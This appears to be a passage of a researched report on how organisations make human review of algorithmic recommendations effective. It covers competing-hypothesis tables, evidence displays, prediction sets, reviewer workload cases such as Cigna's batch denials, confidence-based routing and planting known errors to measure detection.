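These experiments measured bias, so they don't show how many wrong recommendations a reviewer would catch. People do better to resist an anchor that gives little information about the right answer. But recommendations from a system that is right nine times in ten deserve considerable weight, and a reviewer who learns to resist them may reject many correct ones. A caseworker who argues that the deposit was a loan may also start to believe it, as could happen in a premortem.

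### Scoring the evidence in a table

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst works through these steps:

1. List all the explanations that could be true, worded so that only one of them can be.
2. List the relevant evidence.
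3. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence, and mark whether each item fits each explanation.
4. Remove the items that don't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if an assumption or an item of evidence were wrong.
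7. Write down what future evidence would support or contradict the conclusion.

For the £750 deposit, the table might look like this.

| Evidence | Undeclared work | Loan from a relative | Refund from a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| £750 arrived on 12 March | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The payer is a private person | Fits | Fits | Conflicts strongly |
| No similar deposit arrived in other months | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
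| The family has repaid nothing so far | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

The caseworker removes the first row and largely rules out a refund. Work and a loan are tied, with one item against each. The caseworker now knows to look for something that would tell the two explanations apart, such as a message in which the payer agreed to lend the money.

The table leaves out how common each explanation is. Suppose that, among past irregular deposits from work or loans, 10 in 100 were loans, so the odds of a loan are 1 to 9 before the caseworker looks at the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much more common each item of evidence is among loans than among payments for work. Say a private payer is 2.5 times as common, a one-off deposit 4 times and a lack of repayment 0.7 times. If the three items are independent within each explanation, the odds become

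1/9 × 2.5 × 4 × 0.7 = 7/9,

which is a 44% chance of a loan. A caseworker who started from even odds would get 88%. The table also treats the private payer as no help in choosing between work and a loan, because it fits both, although in this example it more than doubles the odds of a loan.

### What happened when analysts used the method

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, randomly assigning half of them to a half-day of training in it. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 items of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. Under Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a 46% chance and the next most likely had 31%.

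| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts were better at setting aside uninformative evidence, but they were no more likely to find the right answer. Most ignored the population shares, which ACH gives no guidance on using. Only five followed ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. The trial therefore tests ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which may differ from how its designers meant it to be used.

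*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. Analysts who used ACH gave probabilities that broke the rules of probability more and were marginally less accurate. Other results are also mostly discouraging. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience of analysis but not among those with it, though only 24 people took part. Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and did not find the expected benefit either.

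The instructions in the tribe experiment named all four tribes, so it did not test whether drawing the table leads people to think of an explanation they would have missed. A caseworker who has never thought of a loan has to come up with that explanation herself, while an analyst in the experiment only had to choose between four named options. The trials are good evidence against relying on ACH's scoring, but weaker evidence against asking reviewers to list other explanations.

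### Evidence without a recommendation

A system could collect the evidence for each explanation so that the reviewer doesn't have to build the table. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it "evaluative AI". The reviewer picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it. The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. In the benefits case, the caseworker could select "loan" and see the private payer and one-off deposit as evidence for it and the lack of repayments as evidence against it, then do the same for "undeclared work".

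Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 lay people. Each judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, with help from a model that was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without knowing which price it concerned. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction.

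| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence alone | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for all three prices did significantly better than both other groups on the Brier score, which penalises being confident and wrong, and they took no longer.

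An office with a more accurate model might not get the same benefit. Showing evidence for every price raised the detection rate by about 21 percentage points and the false override rate by about 7, compared with showing the prediction. Given those increases, showing the evidence reduces errors only if more than about 24% of the model's predictions are wrong. The threshold is probably higher, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still choose the other wrong one.

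People also followed the evidence when it was misleading. For one house, all the model's evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone chose medium although the right answer was high. Hiding the recommendation did not help, because the evidence came from the same model that would have recommended the wrong price.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find the same benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education.

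| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation alone | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Differences in accuracy of this size could be due to chance, partly because each person made only four estimates. The differences in time between the groups with evidence and the two groups without it were statistically significant. The model was also only slightly better than the participants, so any kind of AI help had less room to improve their estimates.

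Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 63% opened it for both sides every time. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% in the evaluative group. This suggests people can leave some of the thinking to the system even when it recommends nothing, although those with AI also had more to mention.

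### A lower standard of proof

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared recommendations with tools for exploring the evidence in an experiment where 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

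The researchers also measured the threshold of evidence people needed before they said a theme was present. On their scale, zero means no leaning towards either answer, and a positive number means a leaning towards "absent". People without AI had a threshold of about 1.16. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with explanations. The evidence tools without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from no AI.

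Benk and Miller consider the lower threshold a hidden bias. In a criminal investigation, it could lead to more false accusations even if overall accuracy stayed the same. But their participants were so cautious without AI that recommendations moved them closer to neutral, which an office might welcome if a missed case does as much harm as a false accusation. The gap between people who saw only a recommendation and those who had only the evidence tools is also small enough to be due to chance, though the gap is clearer for recommendations with explanations.

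Another group could explore alternative interpretations while the recommendation was visible. Their threshold fell by 0.21, about as much as with the recommendation alone. Adding an "other possibilities" tab to an existing screen may therefore change little.

Withholding recommendations may also deprive people of useful help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment with 35 clinicians trained in trauma care, who decided whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no support, a display that organised the patient's information did not make their decisions significantly more accurate (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98), but the same display with recommendations did (1.80, 1.21 to 2.70). Neither display slowed them down.

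The difference between the two displays was not significant, and the recommendations may not have caused it. They appeared only at the end of each case, after many clinicians had already answered. The two displays worked the same way until then, yet among final answers chosen before that point, 64% were right in the condition with recommendations and 55% in the condition with information alone. These figures exclude clinicians who later changed an answer, but few did. The study was also only a partial test of Miller's idea, because the display highlighted abnormal findings and did not set out the case for and against each treatment.

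*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests having several models, built from different sources, argue about the options using formal rules. That might expose misleading evidence if the models make different mistakes, but this is a position paper and reports no trial.

### Why this and not that

A contrastive explanation gives the reviewer the system's reason for choosing one option over another. An ordinary explanation for counting a £750 deposit as income might be that the deposit was irregular. A contrastive explanation would have to include a reason for counting it as income rather than as a loan. If the system has no record of what the money was for, the explanation should reveal that the system had no good reason to choose income.

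In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that predicts which option a person is likely to choose and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. Decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate.

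This is a good reason to use such explanations where an office wants staff to keep learning. It is weaker evidence that they help people catch errors, since a contrastive explanation can still support a wrong choice. These explanations also depend on predicting the reviewer's view. If the system predicts that the caseworker will suspect a gift, its explanation may not mention a loan.

### Showing several answers instead of one

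Some systems can show more options when they are less certain. The best-known method is conformal prediction, in which the system scores the plausibility of every possible answer. Developers run the system on past cases with known answers and choose a cut-off score low enough to include the right answer in, say, 95% of them. For a new case, the system shows every answer that scores above the cut-off, which may be one answer for a clear case and four for a doubtful one.

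Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these sets with 450 people. Participants identified objects in awkward photographs, emotions in online comments or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw a set that was larger when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of set to contain the right answer about equally often. People with the variable sets were more accurate in all three tasks than those who always saw three answers.

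The size of the set therefore seems to give people useful information, so an office should not pad every recommendation with two alternatives. The model's best answer was right 83%, 67% and 91% of the time in the three tasks, but no group saw only that answer, so the trial can't show that a set is better than a single recommendation. Babbar and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, but they chose the pictures partly because the model's best answer was wrong. Cresswell's participants also learned the right answer after every decision, whereas caseworkers may wait months for an appeal or never find out.

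The 95% figure is an average, so a system can reach it while always getting one kind of case wrong. If 95 of every 100 irregular deposits are income, a system that always shows only "income" includes the right answer 95% of the time but never suggests a loan. The figure also holds only while new cases resemble the past ones.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set. A caseworker who sees "income" and "loan" might treat them as equally likely, even if the system gave one a much higher probability.

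### Second opinions and devil's advocates

An office could also show the reviewer another person's opinion. Research on advice, most of it from before AI, finds that people often decide more accurately when they combine independent opinions, and that disagreement between advisers can reduce blind trust in any one of them.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested whether a second opinion changes how much people rely on AI recommendations. In its first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that classified 15 of them correctly. Some also saw the opinion of another person who had judged the same review without AI. Across the paper's experiments, always showing a second opinion reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Letting people choose whether to ask for one reduced overreliance in some cases without increasing underreliance.

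Some of the second opinions were poor, which helps to explain the increase in underreliance. The people with the lowest rate of agreement with the model disagreed with it on about 70% of the reviews, although it was wrong on only 25%, so at least 45 of every 70 of their disagreements were mistakes. An office can avoid some of this harm by checking how often its second reviewers are right when they disagree with the system.

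The participants also worked very fast, with a median time of 176 seconds for the whole first experiment. Each of the 20 film reviews ran to nearly 300 words, so few people can have read them properly. The result shows how hurried people combine two pieces of advice. A caseworker who treats a disagreement as a reason to open the file might do better.

A devil's advocate argues against the recommendation whether or not it seems wrong. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plays this role in a group, opposing either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. In another design, the person and the AI each state a view and then discuss where they differ.

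Because a constant advocate objects to every recommendation, its objection is not evidence that a particular one is wrong, as disagreement from an independent second opinion would be. The reviewer has to judge the arguments. When 10% of recommendations are wrong, the advocate argues against nine correct ones for every wrong one. If its arguments are persuasive, the false override rate could rise quickly.

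One option is for the advocate to object only when a reviewer seems too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that gives people arguments against its answer when their trust is high and arguments for it when their trust is low. But high trust may be justified, and caseworkers might not report their trust honestly if they thought managers could see it.

### Who chooses the alternatives?

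A system that supplies the alternatives also determines which ones the reviewer sees. It might list "undeclared wages", "undeclared rent from a lodger" and "undeclared self-employment". The caseworker could compare these carefully and choose the best supported, but in all three the £750 is income. Like an incomplete list of assumptions, an incomplete list of alternatives could leave the caseworker more confident than no list would.

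The caseworker could instead write down one other explanation before opening the system's list, as suggested earlier for assumptions. None of the experiments above tested this combination. Lord and colleagues' results suggest that prompting people to consider the opposite can help them judge evidence, but their participants weren't working through hundreds of files.

The extra time matters more in an office than in an experiment. In the income and word experiments, decisions took 10 to 20 seconds longer when people explored evidence than when they saw only a recommendation. A caseworker who has to phone the family to tell a loan from wages may wait a day or more for an answer. Kornowicz notes that Miller intended evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. Suspending a family's housing benefit has high stakes, but a large office may consider such suspensions hundreds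 of times a month.

The evidence favours showing alternatives mainly where the system is often wrong, several answers are plausible, and the reviewer can tell them apart using facts in the file. The house-price task, which had all three features, produced the clearest benefit. Where a system is right in nine cases out of ten, showing alternatives could leave more errors than showing only the recommendation. An office could therefore show only the recommendation in clear cases and add alternative explanations where its records show the system often fails, such as cases that depend on one irregular deposit.

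In those cases, the screen should also list writing to the family as an option. If the caseworker puts the chance of a loan at 44%, neither suspending the payment nor dismissing the concern is sensible.

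## What working conditions does substantive review need?

A caseworker who wants to write to a family before suspending its housing benefit needs time to read the reply, records to check it against and permission to keep paying the benefit in the meantime. The caseworker also needs a reason to do this when accepting the recommendation takes one click. Without these conditions, caseworkers can end up approving recommendations without reviewing them, even if their office has adopted every procedure described so far.

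### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled this review for some routine tests and treatments. A program called PXDX checked whether Cigna accepted the procedure on each claim for the diagnosis given. If not, the program marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

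At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX claims they had handled.

Former employees said Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, so more time on the same screen would not have helped much. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had it.

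Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Two Cigna members sued the company, accusing it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California requires, according to The Hospitalist.

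Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Most may have been right if Cigna's list was good, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would never come to light. Cigna had previously paid some claims without reading the files, too. For example, it paid for a nerve test every time until it added the test to the list. It estimated that this change would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. The files still went unread after the change, but patients now had to contest any wrongful denials.

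### Twice as much code for each reviewer

In software companies, a developer usually submits new code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers.

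| | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

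The merge rate fell only slightly, and so did the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change. Neither figure is enough to show that review was working as well as before. The merge rate measures how often reviewers approve changes, so it would also stay high if they stopped looking. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after merging, but they reflect only mistakes that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. They miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain.

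Review can also get worse without more faulty changes getting through, if the code itself improves. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty at first and reviewers catch 60. Later, the tools improve and only 50 changes are faulty, but reviewers catch just 10. In both periods 40 faulty changes get through, although the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. He and colleagues reasonably treat their figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

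When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The growing volume is therefore a more likely cause of the decline than reviewers' indifference to AI's mistakes.

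Research on other projects is mixed. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half for both kinds between early 2024 and June 2026. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), people closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from people. The extra comments could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the changes were more complicated, and a count of comments doesn't measure how many faults reviewers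 caught.

### Approving an agent's requests

An AI agent carries out tasks on a person's computer and may ask permission at each step. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

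In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of requests. The company adds that most requests are probably safe and routine, so the approval rate doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the 30 that users refuse could include all 10 or none. Anthropic has now made auto mode, which skips most of these requests, the default on several plans. It says the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it also promotes the mode as a way for customers to get more work done.

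People who have too much to check may also skip the wrong things. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on mistakes the AI seemed prone to make. Some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may miss the hardest cases. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better screen designs, so they are weak evidence about which approach catches the most errors.

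### High-risk files without a reason

Time does little to help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why the model had given a family a high score.

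The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official who didn't know this could not discount a score that nationality had raised, and might have searched the file for a suspicious fact that did not exist. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money back, which drove many into debt.

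Better information for the reviewers would not have prevented all of this, because the tax authority also applied very harsh rules. A small paperwork mistake could cost a family its entire benefit, and an official who understood the score perfectly would still have had to follow those rules.

Like the Dutch officials, the Allegheny hotline workers had no explanation of their scores, but they could check the scores against other evidence. A list of the factors that raised the score would have helped the Dutch officials if they could check each one and were free to disregard it.

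Reviewers also need to know what a score means. The EDPS describes a tool in Spain's Basque Country that rates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police officers and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output and were unsure how to use it in their decisions.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Some offices make reviewers explain an override but let them accept a recommendation with a click. Suppose a caseworker thinks wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly overriding one, and counts either mistake as a loss of 1. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, accepting it risks an average loss of p and overriding it a loss of 1−p. The caseworker should override when p is above 50%. If writing the explanation feels like a further loss of k, the caseworker will override only when

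p > (1+k)/2.

With k at 0.4, the caseworker accepts any recommendation that seems less than 70% likely to be wrong. This lowers the detection rate but also the false override rate, so the duty could improve decisions where reviewers override too readily.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Release without money bail became the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the law considerably changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose, so the judges' departures from the default were not necessarily mistakes.

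Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default of release for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar moderate risk scores. Judges in counties with larger Black populations also changed their practice less under the law than judges elsewhere. Requiring judges to give a reason did not prevent either pattern.

The law introduced the duty to give reasons at the same time as the mandatory assessment and the default, so neither paper can isolate the duty's effect. The fading suggests that the duty did little to restrain judges once they were used to it, perhaps because a brief stock reason was enough.

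Pressure from managers can deter reviewers from disagreeing much more than having to write a sentence does. In the Polish employment offices described earlier, staff could formally override the algorithm's profile of a job seeker, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Some Allegheny hotline workers also felt pressure from management to follow high scores.

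An office could require a reason for agreement as well. In the calculation above, agreeing and overriding would then take equal effort, so the caseworker would again override at 50%. There is little direct evidence on whether this works in practice. The chatbot experiment described earlier is discouraging, since having to respond to a warning in writing did not clearly help people. Reviewers can also give a stock reason without considering the case. Cigna's doctors signed letters that gave "not medically necessary" as the reason for denials they had submitted in batches. The form might work better if it asked for the one fact that most supports the decision and where in the file to find it, though that too needs testing.

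### Being answerable for accuracy

Reviewers may take more care if they expect to answer for their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who were not held accountable.

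The result was less straightforward for professionals. In an earlier study of airline pilots, published in 1998 by Mosier, Skitka and other colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

What reviewers have to answer for, and to whom, also matters. Cigna's scorecards and Robodebt's targets held staff to account for volume. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder only when they know before deciding that they will have to explain their reasoning, and don't know which answer the listener prefers. When people know the preferred answer, they tend to give it. A caseworker whose manager wants more suspensions may therefore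 respond to accountability by suspending more families.

Some evidence supports training reviewers on examples of the system's failures. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid failing during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but some still accepted wrong ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends showing reviewers a sample of cases the system got wrong and teaching them how to respond to its most common failures.

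In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag). A caseworker who learns to question recommendations to suspend could still overlook families the system fails to flag, so an office should include missed cases in the training examples. It could also refresh the training with seeded errors, which the next section discusses as a test of attention.

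### Blame without control

Holding reviewers responsible for errors they cannot prevent gives an office someone to blame but does not improve its decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

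One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from the stall that followed. The EDPS notes that they lacked adequate training for handling the aircraft without automation in such a situation, which the label "pilot error" leaves out.

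Sometimes the operator and the organisation are both at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to ensure its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

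Elish objects to holding reviewers accountable for results they don't control, so she doesn't rule out all accountability. An office can fairly ask a caseworker why she did not open a bank statement that was on her screen. If she had two minutes per case and no access to the statement, the office should question whoever designed the job instead. The EDPS similarly recommends that when an operator misses an alert, organisations ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures gave the operator too little help.

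The laws described earlier require many reviewers to have authority and competence. An office that wants to hold its caseworkers responsible should also record their caseloads, the documents they could open and how their managers responded to overrides. Without this record, people investigating a wrong suspension will find little about the conditions in which the caseworker named on the decision made it.

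### Choosing which cases a person sees

An office without enough staff to review everything could send them only the cases about which the system is least certain. This is called routing. If r is the share of wrong recommendations that reach a reviewer and d the share of those that the reviewer catches, the overall detection rate is

c = r × d.

Even a perfect reviewer cannot raise c above r.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how much r can depend on technical choices that a manager may never see. She had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight configurations, which varied, for example, in whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason first. Each matched the human coders' topics on 68% to 70% of the questions. She then applied the same hypothetical rule to each configuration, flagging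 for review any output with a confidence score below 0.99.

| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on outputs not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of errors that would reach a reviewer (r) | about 65% | about 2% |

The last row is calculated from the others and counts a disagreement with the human coders as an error. The default configuration would send about two thirds of its errors to a reviewer, while the reasoning configuration would send almost none. An office that switched from the default to the reasoning configuration could lose nearly all of its human review without seeing a meaningful change in accuracy.

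The scores for the reasoning configuration may not have measured confidence in the final answer. Yorke's procedure read the score at one point in the output, possibly before the model had settled on a topic. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an office building its own routing rule could make the same mistake, and would notice only if it checked which errors the rule missed.

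Routing can make review much more worthwhile when the scores are informative. Under the default configuration, about 55% of the flagged outputs and 16% of the unflagged outputs were wrong. By the inequality in the first section, a reviewer reduces errors among the flagged outputs if their detection rate is more than about 0.8 times their false override rate. Among the unflagged outputs, the detection rate would have to be more than about 5 times the false override rate. The experiment included no reviewers, so it cannot show what rates they would achieve.

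Another approach is to run several configurations and review the cases on which they disagree, but this misses the errors that all the configurations share. For 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same topic and the human coders gave another, which accounts for about half of the default configuration's errors. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes, since a question can reasonably belong to two topics.

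A benefits system that always treats deposits as income would make a similar error in every configuration. It could classify the sister's loan as income with high confidence each time, so the file would never reach a caseworker. The random sample suggested earlier would include some of these files. The EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened if an office samples decisions after they take effect. The caseworker should therefore see the sampled file before the payment stops.

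### Dividing the work

Even with good routing, a case reviewer sees one file at a time, so other people have to watch the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues, whose three-layer framework the first section introduced, argue that an organisation has to assign the roles in each layer deliberately, train people for them and set aside time for the work.

Their example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors use the tool's output to make urgent decisions about patients. A senior radiologist audits those decisions for problems with the diagnoses, while clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance. The organisation has to give the doctors who make the urgent decisions a way to report problems to the senior radiologist and the safety officers. A compliance officer may use reports from patients to demand that the developers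 retrain the model.

The framework also separates three goals, each more demanding for people than the last. The first is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, the second is to catch the system's errors, and the third is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. An office that wants only the first may need an alarm and someone trained to respond to it, but one that expects the third has to give its caseworkers the time and records they need to disagree with the system correctly.

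The framework is a proposal, and it includes no trial of whether dividing the work of oversight reduces harm. Adding people does not always add checking. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment on training, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Layers of oversight could fail in a similar way if each assumes that another has done the checking. A benefits office can reduce that risk by giving each layer different evidence, so that the caseworker checks the family's documents while the monitor compares error rates across thousands of families.

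## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

The records most offices keep don't show whether review works. A signature shows that a caseworker closed the case, and a timer shows how long it was open. An override rate shows how often reviewers disagreed with the system, but not whether they were right. The two reviewers in the first section had the same override rate, but one removed 40 errors and the other added 40.

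An organisation needs to know how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations (the detection rate) and how often they override correct ones (the false override rate). To calculate either rate, it has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can plant errors, have someone decide a sample of cases again, or wait for outcomes that show who was right. It can also randomly assign cases or reviewers to different procedures and compare the results.

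### Planting known errors

An office can seed errors by taking cases whose right answer it has already established, attaching a wrong recommendation to each and mixing them into the reviewers' ordinary work. It then counts how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers override. Most of the extra work is in preparing convincing cases and reviewing them.

Suppose the benefits office plants 50 errors and its caseworkers catch 30. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. That is enough to rule out both a rubber-stamp review in which caseworkers catch only 5% of errors and a manager's claim that they catch 90%.

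The detection rate alone doesn't show whether review reduces errors. If 10% of real recommendations are wrong, review that catches 60% of them reduces total errors only if caseworkers override fewer than 6.7% of the correct ones. That limit would be about 5% at the low end of the interval for the detection rate and 8% at the high end. An office that overrides 2% of correct recommendations can therefore conclude that review helps, but one that overrides 6% can't tell.

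Fifty errors are also too few to compare two procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, the office would need about 360 seeded errors under each procedure. If 20 caseworkers share the 50 errors, each sees two or three, far too few to judge any individual caseworker.

The interval allows only for chance. The estimate may also be biased, mainly because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Suppose 25 of the 50 were wrong totals and 25 were loans counted as income, and the caseworkers caught 24 of the totals but only 6 of the loans. If loans make up 80% of the system's real errors and wrong totals the rest, the detection rate for real errors would be about 38%. Mistakes found on appeal are a good model for planted errors, though they include only those that families noticed and contested.

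Kasneci and Kasneci propose the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch as one indicator of whether human oversight is real, but they did not test it.

### False knives in real luggage

Airports have long used this method. In threat image projection, an X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener, the security officer who inspects the picture, presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether the system added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again with the added image removed. Airports typically add these images to the pictures of 1% to 4% of bags.

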